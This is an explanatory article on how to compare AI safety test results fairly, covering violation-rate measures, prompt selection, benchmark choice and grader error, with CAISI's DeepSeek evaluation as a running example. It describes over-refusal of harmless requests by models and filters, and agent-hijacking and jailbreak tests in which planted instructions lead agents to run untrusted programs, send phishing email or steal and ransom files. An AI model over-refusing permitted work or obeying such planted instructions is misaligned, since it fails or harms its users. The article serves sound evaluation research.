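# How to make fair safety comparisons between AI models from different developers

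## What it means to say one model is safer than another

Developers, government institutes and academic groups test AI language models for safety by giving them requests or tasks and counting how often they behave unsafely. The share of unsafe runs is the model's violation rate. A comparison of two models' rates on the same kind of test usually reaches the public as a single figure, such as how many times more likely one model is than the other to help a criminal or to obey an instruction that an attacker planted. That figure depends both on the models and on how the testers set up, graded and counted the runs.

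In a prominent evaluation published on September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 public and private benchmarks. Most measured capability, but the safety results drew much of the attention. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they processed. (An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by sending email.) A separate test measured jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure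 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests in that test, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* repeated the "12 times" figure and quoted Congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win votes for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

### The parts of a safety test

CAISI's technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) explains how a hijacking test works. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the testers hide an instruction in the material it has to read for that task (an email, a file, a website). The hidden instruction is to do something else, such as download and run a program from an untrusted address. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden task. CAISI ran these scenarios in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates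 an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. The hijacking part of the DeepSeek evaluation also used AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

To run a safety test, testers choose a prompt set, which is the requests or scenarios the models will face. They also choose a configuration, which is all the settings a model runs under, including its standing instructions, its tools, the randomness of its output and any filters around it. Finally, they choose a grader, which can be a person, a rule or another AI model, to decide whether each answer is unsafe. Grading is fairly easy in a hijacking test, because the agent either sent the phishing email or did not. It is harder in a jailbreak test, where the grader has to decide whether a piece of text gives real help with a crime.

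The last choice is the counting rule, which turns many graded runs into one rate. Using the same model and attacks on five hijacking tasks, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts. The average also weighted the tasks equally, though one was sending a harmless email to a stranger and another was stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

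### One result, several headlines

Even when two violation rates are beyond dispute, there are several ways to compare them. From the 94% and 8% of the jailbreak test a reader can get all of these:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 94 ÷ 8 | 11.75 | DeepSeek nearly 12 times as likely to comply |
| Risk difference | 94 − 8 | 86 points | 86 more harmful answers per 100 requests |
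| Odds ratio | (94 ÷ 6) ÷ (8 ÷ 92) | about 180 | Odds of compliance 180 times as high |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 92 ÷ 6 | about 15 | US models refuse 15 times as often |

(The 11.75 lies close to the "12 times" of the hijacking test by coincidence. They come from different experiments.)

The risk ratio divides one violation rate by the other, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the smaller rate. If the US models had complied with 0.8% of requests instead of 8%, the ratio would have risen from 11.75 to 117.5, while the risk difference would have risen only from 86 to 93.2 percentage points. The ratio also has a maximum, because no model can comply more than 100% of the time. It cannot exceed 12.5 when the reference rate is 8%, or 2 when the reference rate is 50%. A ratio of 2 can mean that the models fail in 100% and 50% of runs, or in 0.2% and 0.1%.

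Counting refusals instead of compliance changes the ratio from about 12 to about 15, although the models haven't changed. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and the ratio of two odds has the same size whichever outcome you count. Here it is the product of the other two ratios (11.75 × 15.33, or about 180). But hardly anyone thinks in odds, and readers take "180 times the odds" to mean "180 times as likely", which is approximately true only when both rates are small. At 0.4% against 0.2%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.004, but at 94% against 8%, the risk ratio is 11.75 and the odds ratio is about 180.

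For someone deciding whether to release a model to the public, the difference between two models' rates of harmful answers is probably more useful than the ratio, because multiplying the difference by the expected number of malicious requests gives the number of extra harmful answers. The ratio better shows that a very safe model is much safer than a fairly safe one. Publishing both rates, with confidence intervals, lets readers calculate whichever they need.

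NIST's summary gives the "12 times" figure without the two rates behind it, but press accounts of the full report give some of the rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 4% for US models on attempts to steal two-factor login codes, a ratio of about 9 and a difference of 33 percentage points. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading US model in none. The difference there is 48 percentage points, but the risk ratio is undefined because the US model's rate is zero. An average of "12 times" over tasks like these depends a good deal on how the testers calculated it.

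### What a rate is an estimate of

Choosing a measure is easier than determining whether two models' rates can be fairly compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly from Microsoft Research, addresses this question for attack success rates, which are violation rates under attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

In an example clinical trial, doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. Saying that a larger share of the first group survived describes these patients. Saying that the treatment improves survival is an inference from these patients to a wider population. Saying that the treatment is superior is a further step, an evaluation that must also account for side effects and perhaps cost. The observed 65%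 is an estimate of the three-year survival rate of the whole population under the new treatment, which is called the estimand. Doctors who compare treatments are comparing estimands, with the estimates as evidence.

A safety test has the same structure. In the scheme of Chouldechova and colleagues, the tester should first write down a threat model with three components: a criterion *s* for what truly counts as an unsafe response, a distribution *D* of harmful requests, and the conditions *C* under which the attacker works. The estimand for a model is then

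α = the probability that *s* marks the response as unsafe, for a request drawn from *D* under conditions *C*.

What the tester observes is something else:

A = the share of *n* particular responses that a particular grader *J* marked as unsafe.

A comparison of A's is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two α's. It would not make sense to compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients the trial had. Similar mismatches occur in AI testing. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests to the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established method. For their own method, they drew 392 responses to each request, picked the most promising and graded that one. For the established method, they drew only one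 response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so most of the gap could come from the difference in how successes were counted. Their study compared attacks, but the same problem would arise in a comparison between models.

The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that A has to be a sound measurement of α. A poor choice of prompts can violate this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a much larger jailbreaking study by Chu and colleagues. They judged that complying with one would clearly breach OpenAI's usage policy, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. More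 runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not fix this problem, because the interval covers only sampling error.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that the estimand measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a tester defines an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is exact and a grader could apply it perfectly, but the result would be worthless. A more realistic worry is that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, so a model that refuses everything counts as perfectly safe.

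### The dispute over CAISI's report

CAISI's jailbreak figures estimate the chance that a model helps with an overtly malicious request, of the kind CAISI collected, when the user applies one well-known technique. Much of the disagreement over the report is about broader claims than this.

The most detailed published criticism of CAISI's evaluation is Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford builds "uncensored" open models, and so has both expertise and a stake in the matter. Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece and objects that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, ignored early American models, and relied partly on private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce. Hartford does not dispute the jailbreaking result, but attributes it to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training.

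The complaint about open models is partly right. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, has openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and CAISI found it at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model. But the "12 times" figure compares R1-0528 with the closed US frontier models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. That comparison is sensible for a company choosing between R1-0528 and GPT-5, which needs to know which is easier to hijack. Finding out whether DeepSeek is unusually careless, or whether open models generally have weaker safeguards, requires a range of open models for comparison, and gpt-oss alone is not enough.

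Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek appears to have answered Hartford directly. Some of CAISI's later work is relevant to the suspicion of bias but does not settle it. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. That is the right safeguard, but it does not show how CAISI chose its benchmarks in 2025. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so it does not rate all Chinese models the same.

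The report described its findings as preliminary and tied to the configurations tested, according to Daily Security Review, but the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week. The results concern three named DeepSeek models, which the company keeps replacing.

### Four faults that often share one name

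People who distrust a comparison often call it confounded. In epidemiology, confounding is a mixing of effects. For example, coffee drinkers get more lung cancer because more of them smoke. When discussing model comparisons, people use the word loosely for at least four problems that need different remedies.

Confounding in the proper sense arises when the models are tested under different settings. Suppose that a closed model would comply with 16% of jailbroken requests by itself, but its provider runs a filter that stops half of the harmful answers. A tester who uses the provider's service measures 8%. If the same tester runs an open model from downloaded weights with no filter and measures 94%, the ratio between the two is 11.75. Without the filter, it would have been 5.9. Both ratios could be useful, but only the second compares the models themselves, and it is often hard to tell which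 one a report contains. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all seven models from local weights, which cannot be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their developers have not released the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models generally come with too little information for reliable comparison, so any claim about one needs convincing evidence that the testers dealt with such problems.

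Uneven selection of prompts can also make a comparison unfair, even when every setting is the same. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks against that particular model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. A tester who used the new attacks on Sonnet and the old ones on a rival would learn almost nothing about which is safer. Giving both models the same prompts does not always fix this, because the results can depend on which model the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in a later public competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones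 too, but the reverse was not true. A shared set of attacks collected from a weak model will therefore tend to make a strong model look safer than it is.

Then there is the grader. If it catches a share TPR of the truly unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, the rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give unsafe answers 50% of the time, and a grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second, a difference that can't be seen from overall accuracy. They also cite a real case in which Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their graders often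 mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but seldom made that mistake with other models.

Grader error distorts large differences less than it distorts ratios. It could not plausibly produce measured rates of 94% and 8% from two equally safe models. But suppose a grader caught every unsafe answer and wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers, for every model. Those measured rates would then correspond to true rates of 93.75% and about 4.2%. The true difference would be about 90 points instead of 86, while the true risk ratio would be 22.5, nearly double the published ratio.

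The remaining case is no fault in the testing at all. The true difference between two models may itself change with the setting, which epidemiologists call effect modification. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has a clear example with two models from the same developer. On harmful requests put plainly, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had a violation rate of 11.67% and DeepSeek-V3.2 a rate of 0.33%. Under jailbreak attacks the rates were 45.33% and 9.60%. So the risk ratio fell from about 35 to under 5 while the risk difference rose from 11 points to 36, and a writer could report with equal truth that attacks narrow the gap between the models or that they widen it. (The ratio of 35 is also fragile. The 0.33% is the average of six harm categories, five of them at zero and one at 2%.)

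This pattern belongs to the models, so better grading or matched settings would not remove it. Averaging the two settings with equal weight only hides it, giving rates of 28.5% and about 5% and a risk ratio of 5.7, which holds in neither setting.

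## Which prompts are asked

A violation rate is evidence about a model's safety only if the test prompts represent some wider population of requests, the distribution *D* in the definition of the estimand. Testers rarely draw prompts at random from such a population, for example from all the harmful requests that a chatbot's users send in a month. They usually write prompts from a provider's list of forbidden uses, have an AI model generate them, or collect attacks that worked on earlier models. Some of these prompts may not be harmful, and others may be in the set only because one particular model once failed on them. The set may also cover some harms much more thoroughly than others.

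### "Harmful" prompts that are harmless

The ten political prompts mentioned earlier belong to a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues published, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. They first tested their models on these prompts without a jailbreak. Violation rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. Rates this high mean either that the models were very unsafe or that something was wrong with the prompts.

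Chouldechova and colleagues found many prompts that a model could answer without breaking any provider's policy, under any reasonable reading. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers published their verdict on each prompt only for the political category, so there is no exact count of such prompts among all 160.

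Chouldechova and colleagues judged seven of the ten political prompts borderline. Most of the seven begin with "Can you" and are worded as questions about whether the model can do something, without the details it would need to do it. One is about campaign materials suited to various demographic groups. Llama 3 responded with an offer to help and a question about which groups, apparently treating the request as one about a marketing campaign. It refused the only clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. A model that answered all ten prompts would have a measured success rate of 100%, though anywhere from one to eight of its answers might breach the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues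 call that conclusion misleading.

Harmless prompts can also distort a comparison between models. If a share *h* of the prompts is truly harmful, the measured rate is

*h* × *v* + (1 − *h*) × *u*,

where *v* is the model's violation rate on the harmful prompts and *u* is the share of harmless ones that it answers. Suppose that 70% of a set is harmful, that model X complies with 2% of the harmful prompts and model Y with 20%, and that both answer 95% of the harmless ones. The measured rates are 29.9% and 42.5%, so a true risk ratio of 10 shrinks to 1.4. If Y is also prone to refusing harmless requests and answers only 40% of them, its measured rate drops to 26%. Y then looks safer than X, although it is ten times as likely to help with something harmful.

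### Which harms the set covers

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Only 72 state their blind spots, such as the possibility that models saw the test questions in training.

Benchmarks with similar names can have different contents. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used software to group the prompts of five open benchmarks by meaning. GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. The median prompt in each of these two is over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. The study didn't test any models on the prompts, but a model that handles privacy well and self-harm badly will presumably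 do better on GretelAI than on WildGuardMix.

Prompts also differ in difficulty across types of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice test in adult content and a graduate-level test in hate speech. A higher violation rate for adult content may then reflect only the prompts, so there is little evidence for a headline that a model is "weakest on adult content".

Giving every harm the same number of prompts does not solve the problem, because users don't ask about every harm equally often. Yu and colleagues took the share of prompts that Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse in several categories of the AIR 2024 benchmark, and multiplied it by how common each category is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm prompts and 15.2% of the sexual ones, a ratio of about 7. But sexual requests are over 100 times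 as common in WildChat. Per million requests, the model would therefore answer about 11 harmful ones about self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the two numbers it multiplies.)

This calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity. A single useful answer about making a biological weapon, for example, may matter more than thousands of explicit stories. The right mix of prompts depends on the decision being made. If testers label each prompt with its category, others can reweight the results later.

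### Prompts chosen because they broke one model

Testers like difficult prompts because the best models pass all the easy ones. An obvious way to find difficult ones is to run a large pool of candidates on some model and keep the ones it fails, but this is unfair to that model.

Suppose testers have 1,000 candidate prompts and two equally safe models. Model A has 200 weak spots, prompts on which it gives an unsafe answer 80% of the time. On the other 800 it does so 5% of the time, so its overall rate is 20%. Model B has the same rates and the same number of weak spots, but shares only 100 of them with A. The testers run every prompt once on A and keep those that get an unsafe answer. On average, they keep 160 of A's weak spots and 40 other prompts that A usually answers safely.

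| Prompts and run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 20% | 20% |
| The 200 kept prompts, original run | 100% | not run |
| The 200 kept prompts, new run | 65% | 37% |

A's rate falls from 100% to 65% on the new run because the selection kept prompts that A failed through bad luck as well as real weakness, and the bad luck does not carry over. This is called regression to the mean. A tester who compares A's original run with a first run of B will make A look nearly three times as unsafe as B. Running A again lowers the ratio to about 1.8, but more runs will not lower it to 1, because the kept prompts still fit A's weaknesses better than B's. The remaining unfairness depends on how many weak spots the models share. If they shared all 200, B's rate would also be 65%, and if they shared none, it would be about 9%.

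OpenAI's recent models were passing its standard test of disallowed content almost perfectly, and OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for ChatGPT agent that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, as one of its main safety benchmarks. According to the GPT-5.5 documentation, OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This is a sensible way to look for remaining faults. But because the set collects the failures of OpenAI's earlier models, a new OpenAI model or a rival's model will probably look better beside them on this set than it would on ordinary traffic.

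Capability tests give good evidence that choosing test items by how one model performs on them can be unfair. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four sets of language questions and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 models as the filter. Stronger filter models generally left questions that were harder for all models. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter model, and the models' ranking depended on which filter was used. The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. A safety benchmark that keeps whichever prompts get models to answer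 runs a similar risk, because the prompts that nearly every model answers will include the harmless ones.

Selecting prompts against several models at once seems to help a good deal. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated a pool of attack prompts with four small open models and kept the prompts that broke the most of these models. On other models, the selected prompts had an average success rate of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the pool. To check whether the benchmark was unfair to the model families used to build it, they rebuilt it without the Llama models, then without the Gemma models, each time retesting two other models from the omitted family. No success rate moved by more than 1.6 percentage points, and the rankings hardly changed.

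This is reassuring, but less than it looks. All four rates fell, as we would expect if the original selection had been slightly unfair to those families. Three of them were around 90% or higher, where most prompts succeed however they are selected. The fourth fell from 7.0% to 5.6%. That drop is only 1.4 points, but it is a fifth of the original rate, enough to change a risk ratio noticeably.

Selecting prompts by how certain models respond can also favour those models. *JMedEthicBench*, a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused. This gives models from those families an advantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) checked for this and found that two of the five families scored higher than models from outside the five. It attributes their scores to strong safety training, which is plausible,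 but a family that refuses more in general would also have had more influence on which questions were kept.

### Benchmarks chosen by the developer

The same problem arises when somebody chooses whole benchmarks after seeing the results. A clear recent example concerns capability, not safety. On May 1, 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on the suite CAISI had chosen in advance, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

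The choice of benchmarks can easily change which model comes out ahead. In CAISI's suite of nine, DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four, the three mathematics tests and one science test. On those four alone, DeepSeek led by an average of 90.8% to 88.3%. On the other five, Opus led by 67.8% to 57.2%. Its largest leads were on two tests that are not public, one of abstract reasoning (63% against 46%) and one of software (60% against 44%).

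The gap CAISI found does not prove that DeepSeek picked its benchmarks to flatter the model. Developers tend to report results on well-known public tests, which they also train towards, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. Either would produce a similar gap.

Choosing tests after seeing the results would be just as misleading with safety benchmarks. If two equally safe models take ten tests, and each test favours one model or the other by chance, either developer has about a 95% chance of finding at least three tests that favour its model, and can publish only those. Fixing the list of tests in advance and publishing every result prevents this. A tester could still choose tests on which it expects a particular model to do badly, so the reasons for the choice should be public too.

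Developers have had many safety benchmarks to choose from. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, cite a survey that counted 102 published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They looked for published results for 24 prominent models on five benchmarks and found none for 13 of the models. The three original Claude 3 models had results on the same three benchmarks, but OpenAI's models mostly had results on a different one or on none, so a reader could hardly compare the two companies. *HELM Safety* ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks.

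### How little safety benchmarks overlap

The choice of safety benchmark matters because benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one is meant to measure (refusal, bias, reasoning and so on) and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models alike. Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly did, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks in the same group was often near zero or negative.

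Some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from the form of the test. One multiple-choice benchmark on refusal gave results more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of refusal tests with free answers. Within a subset of the benchmarks, two tests were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an AI model as the grader than if both covered the same subject. Desai and colleagues do not take weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties.

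*SSP-Bench* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for refusal. It compared how models ranked on newly generated attack prompts with how they ranked on a pool of existing safety tests, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the whole pool τ was −0.016, so the two rankings put a pair of models in the same order about half the time, as expected by chance. The pool mixed tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether it can classify harmful content. With the refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.67, or agreement on about five pairs in six. Benchmarks that test the same behaviour in a similar way can therefore agree fairly well, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from grouping different behaviours under the word "safety".

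The overlap looks smaller for agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and found that they overlap in the risks they cover but leave gaps. Most test external dangers, such as malicious users and planted instructions, and few test whether the agent itself pursues the wrong goal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three broad agent-safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of only 0.22, as might be expected from benchmarks that test different behaviours. A good score on one is therefore weak evidence about the others.

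### Requests that only look harmful

A model can look safe only because it refuses nearly everything. Testers catch this by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in *HELM Safety*, mixes safe and unsafe prompts for this reason. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate.

Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Llama 2 7B Chat had a relatively low rate in *Jailbreak Distillation*. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model being very conservative, and cite earlier work that found it had high over-refusal. The model also had the lowest rate on the 160 prompts of Chu and colleagues. Many of those prompts were harmless, so some of its apparent safety on them was probably over-refusal.

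Filters that a provider runs around a model create the same difficulty. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect safety scores because the providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The benchmark did not establish how many harmless requests the same filters would block. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one filter at a range of settings, and the stricter ones blocked more harmful prompts but also more legitimate ones. The filter blocked nearly all of AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful prompts, over a wide range of settings. The setting made much more difference on the unsafe half of XSTest, which is harder to classify. A test with only blatantly harmful prompts would therefore have shown little of the trade-off.

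Once a test has both parts, someone has to decide how much each counts. Suppose that model X complies with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless look-alikes, while model Y complies with 10% and refuses 5%. A common solution is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model handles correctly. X gets (98 + 70) ÷ 2 = 84% and Y gets (90 + 95) ÷ 2 = 92.5%. X would score higher than Y if the harmful part counted for more than about 76% of the score.

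Even equal weights imply a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If one in ten suspicious-looking requests is really harmful, equal weights treat one harmful answer as nine times as bad as one needless refusal, because harmless requests are nine times as common. On the same assumption, X is the better model only if a harmful answer is at least 28 times as bad. A harmful answer may well be that bad when the request is about weapons but not when it is about medicines, so a single weight for a whole benchmark is hard to justify. Where testers control the filter, they can avoid the weighting by adjusting both systems to refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 5%, and then comparing their violation rates.

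## Who or what grades the answers

A violation rate is the share of answers that a grader marked as violations, so it includes the grader's mistakes. Human graders, keyword rules and AI graders all make mistakes, sometimes more on one model's answers than on another's.

### People, keyword rules and AI models

Testers usually check other graders against human verdicts, but people are slow and expensive, and their work varies. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), two physicians checked 200 answers for privacy breaches and disagreed on only four. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), one of three physicians called only 5.8% of the answers in one set unsafe, then 87.8% in another, where the physician gave nearly identical reasons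 for 79 of 90 answers. Afrasyab discarded that physician's verdicts on the second set.

A keyword rule searches each answer for fixed phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it mistakes answers that contain a stock disclaimer for refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that its rule overcounted refusals for this reason. Pan and colleagues tried a rule on their 200 privacy answers, and it matched the physicians on 81%, while their AI grader matched them on 93%. The rule made 38 errors and the AI grader 14, although Pan and colleagues describe the two as close.

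An AI grader is a language model that receives the request, the answer and written criteria, and returns a verdict. AI graders are now standard in large safety tests because they can grade thousands of free-form answers for little money. Their accuracy depends heavily on the task. Pan and colleagues' AI graders agreed with physicians on 96% of verdicts about whether an answer met a specific medical criterion, but a more elaborate system for detecting medical falsehoods was right only 82% of the time.

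### How grading errors change a rate

As explained earlier, the rate that a grader reports depends on the shares of unsafe and safe answers that it flags, which are its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a grader flags 90% of unsafe answers (its TPR) and 3% of safe ones (its FPR), and checks 1,000 answers from each of two models. The first model gives 120 unsafe answers. The grader flags 108 of them and about 26 of the 880 safe ones, for an observed rate of 13.4%. The second model gives 10 unsafe answers. The grader flags 9 of them and about 30 of the 990 safe ones, for an observed rate of 3.9%. The first model's true rate of unsafe answers is 12 times the second's, but its observed rate is only about 3.5 times as high.

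The false alarms distort the ratio. Without them, both observed rates would be 90% of the true ones and the ratio would still be 12. But with an FPR of 3%, even a perfectly safe model would have an observed rate of about 3%. In the example, about three-quarters of the safer model's flagged answers are harmless. Comparing very safe models by the ratio of their rates therefore requires a grader with hardly any false alarms.

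A grader can have this problem even when its agreement with people is high. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an AI grader recorded which sensitive diagnoses appeared in a model's output, and a human annotator agreed with it on 85% of 300 texts. The grader missed none of the diagnoses that the annotator found. But 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, so it reported a rate of 17%, compared with the annotator's rate of about 11%. Most of the false alarms came from texts that mentioned only symptoms, so a model that often writes about symptoms would probably look worse than it is.

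Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

It resolves the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues in which two equally unsafe models had different observed rates:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
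| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |

The calculation is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16) for the first model and (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) for the second, and both give 50%. In the last row, the tester instead uses the average TPR of 83% and the average FPR of 23% for both models. This is worse than making no correction, because it widens the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

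### Errors that depend on the model

AI graders react to features of an answer that have nothing to do with safety, and models differ in how often they produce those features. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers to safety-related prompts, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 AI graders which version was safer. The right verdict was a tie, but nine graders clearly preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, while Command R strongly preferred the original.

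In a more realistic test, the graders compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the two answers changed it by up to 29 points. Larger graders were not consistently better, and graders that agreed more with human annotators were not necessarily less affected by these changes. If most of the safe answers in a human-labelled sample contain an apology, a grader can score well on that sample just by marking answers with apologies as safe. Using a panel of several graders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

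These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between pairs of answers, whereas testers usually calculate a violation rate by grading each answer separately. The effects may therefore differ in size when answers are graded separately, but their direction is probably the same for most of these graders, so a model that apologises and then complies would look safer than one that simply complies. The length of an answer may also affect its grade. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mazeika and colleagues in which measured attack success fell as models' answers got longer, and suggest that grader error is a plausible reason.

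In a July 2026 study, Afrasyab tested the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 300 medical questions, many with important details missing, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to list the missing evidence and hold back if they had too little to go on. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment plan without enough evidence. With GPT-5.4-nano as the grader, the new instructions cut the unsafe rate from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of almost 25 points. With Claude Sonnet 5 grading the same answers, the drop was only 13.1 points.

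The two graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Sonnet, disagreed on a third of the answers they both graded. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet passed, while the reverse happened 15 times. Two physicians who could not see the graders' verdicts agreed with Sonnet on all 46 of the disputed answers that they could judge.

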